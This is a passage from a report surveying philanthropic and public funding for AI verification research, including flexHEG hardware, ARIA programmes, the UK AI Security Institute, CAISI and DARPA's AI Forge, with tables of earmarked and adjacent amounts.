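| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million over four years from 2025 | Committed | Report on which agreements states could verify |
| IAPS | About $15.8 million, 2024–2025 | Committed | Location verification, contributions to flexHEG design |
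| MIRI | $16.3 million, 2025–2026 | Mostly paid | Compute accounting, plans for data-centre monitoring |

The four institutes received about $45 million, none of it earmarked for verification. If they spent a tenth of it on verification, that would be $4.5 million, slightly more than the main flexHEG round. A quarter would be $11 million, more than Longview expected to award in its call for hardware-enabled mechanisms. The real amount could therefore be several times the documented one, and only the institutes could calculate it.

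Even a generous share would not make up for a lack of engineering funding. Chaver describes a sequence in which a research institute defines a problem and proposes a solution, a technical organisation turns the proposal into something usable, and companies or regulators adopt it. The institutes are the most mature part of that sequence. Chaver finds that, outside the AI companies, technical organisations are underdeveloped and many of the institutes' proposals have nobody to build them.

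### Wider calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving has by far the largest budget of the funders considered here. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient's giving for AI safety at $400 million in 2025, across 226 grants, and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. It forecasts that Longview's will grow from $60 million to $350 million over the same period. Since these budgets are growing so fast, a general shortage of money for AI safety is unlikely to explain why so little goes to verification.

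Related research does not automatically answer the questions verification raises. Baker and colleagues judged that, as of early 2025, most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work, with the flexHEG round and Longview's call as partial exceptions. Academics and companies do plenty of research on computer security, but they usually assume that at least one party, such as the chip's designer or the cloud provider, is trustworthy. Someone who trusts a chip's own performance counters, for example, does not need an outside power sensor. An inspecting state, however, may face a government that is working with the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user to deceive it. Several of the security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this was far from their usual assumptions. A call that merely invites security research will therefore probably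 attract few proposals on verification.

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety over five months. It listed 21 research areas, including ways to make models misbehave, methods for reading their internal states and experiments on whether they fake good behaviour. None is about verifying training or computing. One group of topics, called "trust from first principles", concerns predicting how a model will behave rather than checking what its developer did. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some work outside the list at lower priority. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well, so the omission of verification is weak evidence that anyone considered and rejected it.

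Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline of 25 January 2026, was a much better fit. It covered technical AI governance and international coordination, and offered support to organisations as well as projects. Coefficient Giving did not announce an amount. Chaver directs people with substantial verification projects to this call, which makes it their main route to funding from Coefficient Giving.

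Chaver thinks "secure compute verification" is important and neglected, though this is a personal opinion and not an official position. Chaver estimates that 20 to 30 people contribute to verification at the level of the data centre, compared with 150 to 200 who work on securing critical infrastructure. Many of those counted may spend only part of their time on the problem, and Chaver probably missed independent and unpublished research. Chaver also thinks that AI infrastructure security is most short of experienced people, particularly security engineers from AI companies, cloud providers and national security agencies. If so, a funder that wanted to spend much more on verification could still struggle to find good applicants.

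Through its *Navigators Incubator*, Coefficient Giving will pay people to plan projects in AI security. The first participants will choose among six problems, one of which is verifying that large computing workloads comply with the law or international agreements. Coefficient Giving will match their current salaries, up to a cap, for six months to two years. It hopes some of the projects can grow to $10 million or more. A $10 million project would cost twice as much as all the flexHEG grants of 2024 combined. But participation does not guarantee a grant, and the participants could all choose other problems. No award for a specific verification project has come to light from the incubator or either call, so none of this is confirmed funding for verification research.

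Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offers similarly large grants for a narrower range of subjects. In the 2026 round of its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, it invited proposals for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million and above, lasting one to three years, but did not give a total. The programme aims to explain why models learn the wrong goals, to measure and correct this, and to oversee systems more capable than people. Oversight here means supervising an AI system, whereas verification requires outsiders to check on the people who built it. A researcher could perhaps present a verification tool as an oversight tool, but reviewers were judging proposals on their fit with the programme's research agenda. Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants in summer 2026, and no verification award has emerged.

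The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, has less money. It awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to a little over $300,000. But the wording of its *Request for Proposals* on AI security fits verification research better. The request covers more efficient zero-knowledge proofs for "AI auditing, governance and cooperation". It also covers secure computing environments with tamper-proof logs and hardware attestation, which is a chip's signed evidence of what it is running. Foresight wants some of this technology so that communities can run AI outside centralised control. A treaty that lets governments inspect data centres has a very different purpose, but it would need some of the same engineering.

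The past projects that Foresight gives as examples are:

- formal threat models for using cryptography to secure AI
- tests of how well language models can hack
- security training exercises
- a database of AI security incidents

None of them is AI verification. Foresight is also changing the programme's focus, and warned applicants that it would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. An academic group working on zero-knowledge proofs could still get a useful grant, but a team that needs a rack of chips, sensors and a secure room would require several times Foresight's usual maximum.

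Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropic partners that include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as more than $10 million, including corporate money that the totals exclude. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), titled "AI Agent Verification and Evaluation", offered up to $500,000 for projects of a year or less. Its main verification topic was whether an AI agent is genuine or an impostor, not how developers train or use AI.

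Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists the resulting grants. Eleven recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, shared over $5 million for projects such as monitoring agents for deception, detecting dangerous proteins and testing AI hacking skills. None of the project titles mentions checking how a developer trains a model or uses its chips. The Forum, an industry body that took over the fund's management in 2025, plans to use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security, which could include verification.

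*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, worth about $1.16 million, from Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity. Three, totalling $763,000, were for evaluating AI models and making the results comparable. The other two supported a British think tank's communications and a network that coordinates AI policy organisations. Much of the evaluation money was tied to a deadline, because the European Union's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and needed tests it could use. Verification has no equivalent deadline, since no treaty yet obliges anyone to verify AI training. The grants are consistent with donors preferring work that an existing regulator needs now, but five grants from one small fund cannot establish what philanthropists in general want, and Founders Pledge is also among the donors to RAND's centre.

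### Workshops, small grants and new recruits

Some funding goes to bringing researchers into the field. On 17 May 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety held a verification workshop in San Francisco alongside a large academic conference on computer security. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists starting new collaborations and introducing researchers to funders among the organisers' aims. Chaver was among the speakers. The conference was a sensible venue because security researchers have the necessary skills but seldom consider an adversary that controls the whole supply chain.

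The cost of the workshop is not public. The cover image of *AViD Workshop 2026* shows Longview's logo next to those of the two hosts, which suggests that Longview helped to pay. Any contribution would be earmarked for verification, since that was the purpose of the event, but there is no amount to add to the total.

At the workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, one of the universities funded in the flexHEG round, presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware. The flexHEG money may have supported this research, though the workshop summary does not link the two.

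The organisers followed the event with quick research grants on the same topics, with applications due by 8 June. They did not publish a budget. FAR.AI runs a separate grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. Some of that money may have paid for the quick grants, but the programme covers AI safety research as a whole, so the $12 million can't be counted as verification funding.

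The same caution applies to the larger sum announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. FAR.AI planned to use some of the money for a technical governance team that would develop ways to verify developers' safety claims. It also planned to double its technical research team to more than 30 people and set up fellowships, and it did not say how much would go to the governance team.

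The other opportunities in mid-2026 were small. The Institute for Progress invited proposals on AI verification and evaluation, offering each winner $10,000 and help finding funding and a team. The award pays for writing a good plan, but carrying it out requires another funder. A week-long hackathon in Cambridge let participants pitch to funders and employers. These are cheap ways to find people, and they make sense if Chaver is right about the shortage of talent. Their success depends on whether larger grants are available a year or so later, when the recruits have something to build.

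No philanthropic fund devoted solely to AI verification seems to have opened in 2026, though it is less clear whether anyone launched a prize. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends large bug bounties, which would pay outsiders for finding flaws in proposed verification systems. A large bounty would be most useful once there is a prototype worth attacking. Baker and colleagues would begin with development and pilots, then bring in world-class red teams, and leave manufacturing until last, because the best attackers and the chipmakers have little time to spare.

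## British public money: ARIA and the AI Security Institute

Two British public bodies fund research close to AI verification. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious projects in many fields. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the risks of advanced AI. Their three largest relevant programmes have announced budgets totalling about £136 million, or roughly $180 million. That is about 35 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund earmarked for flexHEGs in 2024, but hardly any of it is for verification. The clearest exception is a set of reports on flexHEGs that ARIA commissioned for an unknown sum.

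### How ARIA awards money

ARIA gives its Programme Directors a great deal of control. ARIA's *Applicant guidance* describes programmes of £10 million to £100 million, in which a director selects projects that are meant to work together. Directors can also award "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000 each to ideas outside the programmes.

AI verification could qualify for ARIA funding. ARIA looks for capabilities that would bring large benefits and that nobody is likely to develop without its help. A tamper-proof enclosure that two rival states both trust would fit that description. Even the smallest ARIA programme would provide about two and a half times as much money as the flexHEG grants of 2024. But no ARIA programme has AI verification as its main subject, so funding depends on whether a director with another goal finds verification useful.

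ARIA is unusually open about its spending after an award. Every quarter it lists new contracts and grants above £25,000 and each payment above that amount. Readers can therefore tell committed money from paid money, which they can't do from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's results. ARIA's registers usually name only the recipient and the programme, so readers need other sources to find out what an award is for.

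### The flexHEG reports

ARIA commissioned a three-part study of flexHEGs, proposed secure processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, according to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025). The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which they completed in April 2025, introduces the system and its limitations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) assesses whether flexHEGs could support a comprehensive agreement on developing and deploying frontier AI. The commission therefore counts as earmarked funding.

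ARIA also contributed staff. David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, two of part one's four authors, were running its Safeguarded AI programme at the time. Their salaries were a cost of the research but would not be recorded as an award.

No price for the commission has been found. As a rough guess, if the two outside authors each spent six months on the reports at £120,000 a year including overheads, the work cost £120,000. The totals exclude this guess, but it suggests that ARIA paid for a design study rather than a prototype.

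Petrie and colleagues recommend part two to readers who want to fund the technology or help develop it. ARIA does not seem to have started funding it straight away. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists 19 new awards under Safeguarded AI and the related seed scheme from July to September 2025, the quarter after the reports came out. None went to a company or university from the flexHEG round.

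### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It is mostly about formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aims to produce open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write software, scientific models and control systems, and to prove them correct.

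If a neural network controlled part of a power grid, engineers would first describe the grid mathematically, then write a specification, such as a limit on how much the controller may raise the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing. An AI system would then search for a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the controller meets the specification. If the goal is stability, the certificate could be a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. Finding the certificate may take an enormous search, but checking it takes little computation, so the engineers only have to trust a small checking program.

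The approach has worked on a modest scale. Ammann's updated thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), cites an American defence project in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs has tended to grow disproportionately as systems get larger, and Ammann hopes AI will change this.

A proof of this kind could show a grid operator that the controller is stable, but it would not show a foreign government how many chips were used to train the controller or whether the same company was also training an undeclared model.

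#### The projects

ARIA lists 22 projects on the programme's mathematical theory. Judging by their titles, all are about describing systems formally and proving things about them, and none is about checking a developer's claims about training or hardware. Some of the names could mislead anyone searching for AI verification grants. One project is called "Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification". Another, about programming with category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), belongs to the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, which received at least £51,718 from ARIA in the summer of 2025.

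The larger contracts are for software. ARIA made nine Safeguarded AI awards in July to September 2025, worth £14.8 million in total. Obsidian Systems, Ink & Switch and Hash received 69% of that money. ARIA has since begun funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In the call for these projects, it offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified security software and £2 million to £3 million for a red team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

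#### Where it overlaps with AI verification

The closest overlap is in the programme's work on sociotechnical integration. Ammann points out that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question. A developer could, for instance, prove that one model is safe and then deploy a different one. The developer may also want to keep the details of the system private. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing as starting points and says that both need more work. Treaty inspectors would face a very similar problem.

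But it is only one of three themes in one of the tooling effort's four parts, and ARIA aimed its call for that part at economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists. They may produce useful ideas about who should trust a proof and why, but they are unlikely to build the cryptography.

Ammann's examples of possible applications include proving that a processor matches its design and that firmware works correctly with its hardware. A flexHEG would need such firmware, since a bug in the secure processor could let a chip's owner escape the rules. Easier proofs would help anyone who builds one, but they would help makers of medical devices just as much, so the funding is adjacent to AI verification research.

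#### The change of direction

The programme was originally somewhat closer to the subject of international agreements. Under its first thesis, from early 2024, it aimed partly to build a consensus that powerful AI should only be deployed through "gatekeepers", systems that would check its outputs against a safety specification. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, but later cancelled the award and moved the money to tooling.

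Ammann says the programme changed direction because AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers came to look less likely. In response to the second change, ARIA concentrated on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. This is reasonable for a programme that ends in 2027, because secure software is useful even without an international agreement. But it conflicts with the flexHEG designers' argument for starting verification research before governments need it.

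The £59 million therefore counts as adjacent funding.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has a budget of nearly £50 million and aims to enable AI agents to coordinate securely on people's behalf, in both the digital and the physical world. For example, if two companies' agents agreed on a delivery, each would need evidence that the other side had kept the agreement.

The programme has three tracks. The first is the Arena, where teams will compete for a prize pool of several million pounds by showing that their agents can cooperate safely with others that may be trying to cheat them. The second funds open-source tools that work out what a user needs, negotiate, design secure protocols and report the result in a way others can check. The third funds basic research, including three new research centres. In its first call for the second and third tracks, ARIA (2026) offered grants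 of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months.

Much of this engineering would be useful for AI verification. The programme's thesis discusses hardware attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence. An agent could use this evidence to prove that it is running the negotiating software it claims to run. A data centre could use it to prove that its chips are answering customers' questions and not training a forbidden model.

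ARIA also told applicants that the basic research track covered tamper-resistant hardware. A team developing an enclosure for AI chips could therefore apply for a grant of up to about three times the largest one in the flexHEG round.

Commercial users can usually trust the chipmaker, but a state checking on a rival may not be able to. Scaling Trust might therefore produce many of the components needed for verification between states without testing them against attacks by a rival state.

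Before the main programme, ARIA set aside £200,000 for about ten short exploratory projects and funded 14, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The subjects ARIA lists include digital identity for robots, molecular memory and cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data. Work on supply-chain data might one day help to trace AI chips, but none of the project titles mentions AI training or the chips used for it. The call is broad enough that the main awards could include more closely related work, so the earmarked share of Scaling Trust is uncertain.

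ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), its register for April to June 2026, lists a planned £10 million rolling call for Scaling Trust and Safeguarded AI together, with the first agreements expected in December. ARIA warns that such plans are not commitments. The £10 million may also come from the two programmes' existing budgets, so adding it to them could count it twice.

#### ARIA's payments to Amodo

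Amodo Design, one of the companies building the Arena, received the largest flexHEG grant. ARIA's payment registers also list payments to Amodo of £964,095 in July to September 2025 and £605,128 in April to June 2026. These total about £1.57 million, more than Amodo's flexHEG grant, and readers could easily mistake them for British support for verification hardware.

ARIA chose Amodo as a founding "activation partner", a company that helps other researchers, to build equipment they could not otherwise get (ARIA, 2026). At the time, Amodo was supporting 32 ARIA-funded teams. Many of ARIA's projects are in fields like biology and robotics, so its payments to Amodo are not evidence that it funded verification research. The payments may have helped that research indirectly, by keeping skilled hardware engineers employed at a company that also works on verification.

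### Opportunity seeds

ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the agency's first relevant set of seeds, 15 in all, each worth up to £500,000. Ten awards in the 2025 register ranged from £87,889 to £499,977 and totalled £2.9 million.

The only title that mentions hardware is "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", a project by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham. Giacobbe also leads one of Safeguarded AI's theory projects, on certificates for proving how systems behave over time. The seed is therefore probably also for formal verification, in this case proving that an AI system works safely on the hardware that runs it. If this reading is wrong, the project would add at most £500,000 to the earmarked total.

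The other seeds include benchmarks for formally verified software, the theory of how neural networks learn, and ways to uncover information that a model contains but does not output. This research could make AI safer, but an inspector could not use it to catch a developer who lied about a training run.

Small ARIA awards can grow quickly. Galois, which is building one of the benchmarks, received a contract for £177,006 in July 2025. In June 2026, ARIA extended the contract and raised its value to £3.4 million, about 19 times the original amount. A verification team with a promising small project might hope for a similar increase.

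AI verification research may have its best chance of ARIA funding in the newer set of opportunity seeds, under the heading "Trust Everything, Everywhere". In its call for proposals, *Opportunity seeds* (2026), ARIA offered £10,000 to £500,000 per project and expected to fund about ten at first, so the initial awards could total up to £5 million. It planned to notify applicants in late August 2026 and then accept proposals continuously. Most of the work must normally take place in the United Kingdom.

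The call includes hardware and silicon security among its fields. One of ARIA's examples is a coating whose quantum state changes when someone breaks through it, leaving evidence that nobody can forge. If it worked, inspectors would find such a coating very useful on server enclosures. Most of the other examples are much further from AI, such as molecules that record changes deep inside living tissue.

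ARIA's rules exclude commercial products, which could be a problem for start-ups that intend to sell enclosures or sensors. ARIA also favours research that would not happen without its support. Verification researchers could easily make that case, since so few other funders pay for their prototypes.

### The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

AISI funds outside research through its Alignment Project. Alignment research is about making AI systems follow human intent and remain under human control, not about whether their developers keep to a rule. Alignment and compliance are independent, so a perfectly aligned model could still have come from an illegal training run.

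The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners later added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this.

The money comes from foreign and private sources as well as British public ones. The original partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder. Microsoft, an Australian government department and several philanthropic funds and investors joined later. Excluding OpenAI's contribution, the total is £21.4 million, which still includes money from other companies. AISI does not break this sum down by partner, so the British government's share is unclear.

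AISI received more than 800 applications for the grants, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 for their relevance, feasibility, innovation and the ability of the team, then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final assessment, and 60 projects received funding, about 7% of the applications. A verification proposal would have had to compete with hundreds of others that fitted the programme's purpose better.

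AISI describes three of the 60 as illustrations of the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, the "verifier", checks them.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help to control AI systems, including what those systems should remember or forget.
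- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

LawZero's "verifier" is another case where the word is misleading, because it checks an AI system's reasoning and not its developer's conduct. The Stanford project is slightly relevant to checking developers, since more predictable training might make it easier for an inspector to judge whether a declared run could have produced a particular model. But the researchers want to steer models towards safer behaviour, and any benefit to inspectors would be incidental.

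The other 57 could include a few verification projects, so the earmarked amount may be more than zero, but it is probably small. The first 60 grants would average £450,000 if AISI had spent the entire £27 million on them, and it planned a second round. Three verification projects of average size would therefore come to less than £1.35 million.

AISI can also spend money outside the Alignment Project, through other grants and contracts. A contract to test a verification device or evaluate a model confidentially would fit its security work better than an alignment grant would, but no such contract has come to light.

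### The red team at Lucid Computing's testbed

A government is definitely involved in one verification project, although it is not clear which government. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification mechanisms on racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. According to Amodo, a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the negative ones. This is valuable because companies have little incentive to publicise successful attacks on their own security products.

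Amodo does not say who sponsors the red team, which country the sponsor is from or how much it pays. The sponsor could be AISI, an American agency or another government. ARIA's red team for Safeguarded AI is unlikely to be the same team, since its job is to attack formally verified software. The timing also fits poorly, because applications for that role closed on 1 July 2026 and Lucid's testbed was already operating when Amodo described it that summer.

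The red team's funding is earmarked for verification because the team's purpose is to test verification mechanisms. However, it adds nothing to the British total because neither the sponsor nor the amount is identified.

### Earmarked and adjacent pounds

Adding adjacent amounts in the table could count the same money twice, because ARIA is a partner in the Alignment Project and may have paid its contribution from one of its other budgets. The figures for seeds are upper limits, calculated by multiplying the number of projects by the maximum of £500,000 per project.

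| Source of funding | Earmarked for AI verification | Adjacent | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's flexHEG reports | Amount unknown | None | Committed; reports published in 2025 |
| Safeguarded AI | None identified | £59 million | Announced; £14.8 million committed in July–September 2025 alone |
| Scaling Trust | Uncertain | Nearly £50 million | Announced |
| Mathematics for Safe AI seeds | None identified; £0.5 million at most if the hardware project qualifies | Up to £7.5 million | Committed |
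| Trust Everything, Everywhere seeds | Uncertain | Up to about £5 million | Announced |
| Alignment Project | Uncertain, probably small | £21.4 million, excluding OpenAI's £5.6 million | Announced; partly committed to 60 projects |
| Red team at Lucid Computing's testbed | Amount and country unknown | None | Committed |

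## Public money in the United States and other countries

No US federal programme since 2023 is known to have AI verification as its stated purpose. The nearest equivalents are a small government office that tests AI models and a new defence research programme on making AI reliable. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the essay on hardware-based verification, proposed several dedicated programmes. None had identifiable public funding by early December.

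American budget figures are easy to misread because a sum can appear in several official documents before anyone can spend it. The administration requests an amount. Congress may then authorise it, which gives a programme a legal basis and usually a funding target, but it must appropriate the money in a separate law, normally once a year. Money appropriated for research grants is still only an announced sum until the agency awards it to a named recipient.

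### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration, is the American counterpart of Britain's AISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It would be a reasonable place for verification research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that the Commerce Department also has the government's leading semiconductor experts and handles export controls on AI.

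CAISI's budget is small, though. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with up to $10 million for work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. That limit does not show how much CAISI actually spent. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts CAISI's existing funding level at $11.0 million and does not explain the difference.

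The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The extra money would pay for testing commercial AI systems, particularly for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. CAISI would also analyse Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress. This is mostly model testing rather than AI verification, but the request also covers collaborative research on securing commercial AI, which could include some verification, so CAISI's budget counts as adjacent funding. Although CAISI's budget would grow, the same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

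On 25 June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for six years. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million and promised to work on the figure later.

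| Annual amount for CAISI | Fiscal year | Source of the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | Congress | Appropriated |
| $28.0 million | 2027 | Administration | Requested |
| $20 million | 2027–2032 | House science committee | Approved in committee; no later vote has come to light |
| $100 million | 2027–2032 | Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn |
| $50 million to $100 million | Not specified | America First Policy Institute, a think tank | Proposed |
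| At least $84 million | Not specified | IFP | Proposed |

Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget by early December, two months into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. The committee's bill, *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. A stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws normally continue the previous year's spending, so CAISI probably still had about $10 million a year for all its work.

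### AI Forge

The largest relevant research programme is AI Forge, which pays universities to work on AI problems that matter for national security but offer companies little immediate profit. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, and with help from CAISI.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university research teams, sets out 15 research challenges that draw on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. Five challenges concern interpretability (understanding why an AI system behaves as it does), five concern control (keeping the system to its operator's intentions), and five concern resisting deliberate attacks. None is about finding out how much computing a developer uses or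 what its chips are doing.

The challenge closest to AI verification concerns provenance, a checkable record of an AI system's history from training to deployment. Suppose the army buys a planning assistant built on a commercial model. The supplier would sign each component cryptographically, store every version in a secure registry, and run the same tests on the old and new versions to compare their behaviour. The army could then check what it was running and which parts other AI systems had written. Such a record would not reveal undeclared models, which a treaty inspector also has to find.

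As part of the provenance work, DARPA wants reproducible training pipelines, which would let someone repeat a training run and get the same result. This could directly help inspectors who use recomputation, because they could not treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating if honest re-runs often gave different results. But a project on reproducible training for the armed forces would still count as adjacent funding unless its stated purpose included checking on developers.

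AI Forge also uses "verification" to mean checking an AI agent's behaviour rather than its developer's. The challenge on sandboxes, which are restricted environments for AI agents, covers "risk-tiered verification", where only an agent's most dangerous actions need approval in advance. The challenge suggests statistical auditing for the rest.

The guide does not include funding amounts, but DARPA gave figures in a separate request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), published on 1 June. DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. If it made five awards a year within that range, they would total $3.75 million to $15 million. A mid-sized award would exceed the largest flexHEG grant of 2024.

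Only US universities can lead the projects, and DARPA expects to limit key researchers to US citizens and permanent residents. It wants participants to share their intellectual property, preferably under open-source licences.

The request was not a call for proposals, and DARPA said that responding could not lead directly to a contract. Nearly 130 universities responded, according to DARPA's web page *AI Forge*. In August 2026, the programme's online portal, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions, no open challenges and no active projects. AI Forge is therefore adjacent funding, and no award was publicly known by December.

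### Other federal agencies

Outside AI Forge, there is no known NSF or DARPA programme for AI verification, although both agencies have supported general research on zero-knowledge proofs. In August 2026, IFP urged them to "set up" verification programmes, which also suggests that no such programme was public at the time.

Verification researchers might get some help from the National AI Research Resource, which has run as a pilot since 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing, data and tools. The House science committee voted 29–0 to make it permanent, Roll Call reported. Remote access to chips would be enough for a team studying proofs of training, but a team building network taps or tamper-proof enclosures needs hardware it can open, modify and sometimes break, which a shared national facility is unlikely to allow. The resource also serves AI research in general, so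 its budget is not dedicated to verification.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It has no known public programme on AI verification, but this is weak evidence that it funds none, because some intelligence research is classified. The agencies have an obvious interest in detecting secret data centres and could be funding work on this without disclosing it.

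The energy department's national laboratories have long worked on nuclear verification, which gives them some of the right skills for designing sensors and tamper-evident seals. They have no known awards for AI verification. IFP's main recommendations on verification assign tasks to CAISI, DARPA, the NSF and the intelligence agencies, but not to the laboratories. That seems like an omission, because few other engineers have built equipment that two hostile governments had to trust.

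A government pays for the red team at Lucid Computing's testbed. If it is the US government, that funding would be a small exception to the lack of earmarked US money for AI verification.

### The July 2026 statement on pacing

Interest in public funding grew after *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of the leading AI companies. More than 1,300 people, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, had signed it by the time IFP published its plan.

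The signatories were concerned that AI systems would take over the research that improves AI, and that this might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. Companies and countries might then want to slow down, but each would fear falling behind if it did so alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a particular budget or name an agency to do the work. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that AI companies should start designing such tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

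IFP partly agreed with the signatories' reasoning. It found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but was much less certain how far this will accelerate progress or how dangerous it will be. It recommended steps that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small.

It also defined "pacing" more specifically. Governments and companies would identify in advance which kinds of automated research were too risky. A company that crossed this threshold would have incentives to move researchers and computing power into safety work, or into making existing AI more widely useful. AI could still improve faster under this version of pacing than it does today.

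Such a selective agreement would need good verification. IFP thinks that to make an agreement reliable now, governments would probably have to inspect data centres on a large scale or shut them down. It warns that without better tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". This is a strong argument for funding the research, even for people who oppose slowing AI down, because more selective limits require more precise verification.

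It also means the tools have to do more than enforce a limit on training. AI agents that do research may use chips in much the same way as AI agents that serve customers. A power sensor that can recognise a large training run might not distinguish between these two uses, so inspectors would need to learn something about the content of the work. IFP describes one possibility, a trusted AI system that inspects confidential records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The company under inspection might try to manipulate this system with specially prepared records, and IFP expects a constant contest between attackers and defenders.

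### The proposed verification consortium

IFP's plan centres on an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. Through the consortium, government, AI companies and philanthropists would decide which claims about AI they wanted to be able to check, set deadlines for the necessary technology, and give grants to the teams building it. IFP says that no organisation is currently responsible for making sure verification tools are ready if governments need them soon. It also says that barely 50 people in the world work on the technology, by what it calls optimistic measures.

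Philanthropists could set up the consortium on their own, but IFP would prefer government involvement from the start. Competing AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads. Officials also know more about what an international agreement would have to verify, and their participation would give people confidence that the technology is viable.

Other countries may be less willing to trust technology that the US government helped to develop. IFP acknowledges this drawback and would ideally include other governments, but thinks speed matters more. Putting speed first is sensible for tools that American companies will use to check on one another. It is riskier for devices that would have to go inside Chinese data centres, since redesigning them later to satisfy Chinese experts could use up the time saved.

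#### Testbeds and prizes

The consortium would arrange shared testbeds, which are racks of advanced AI hardware that several verification teams could modify and attack to test their ideas. AI companies and cloud providers would donate much of the equipment, which many of these teams cannot afford.

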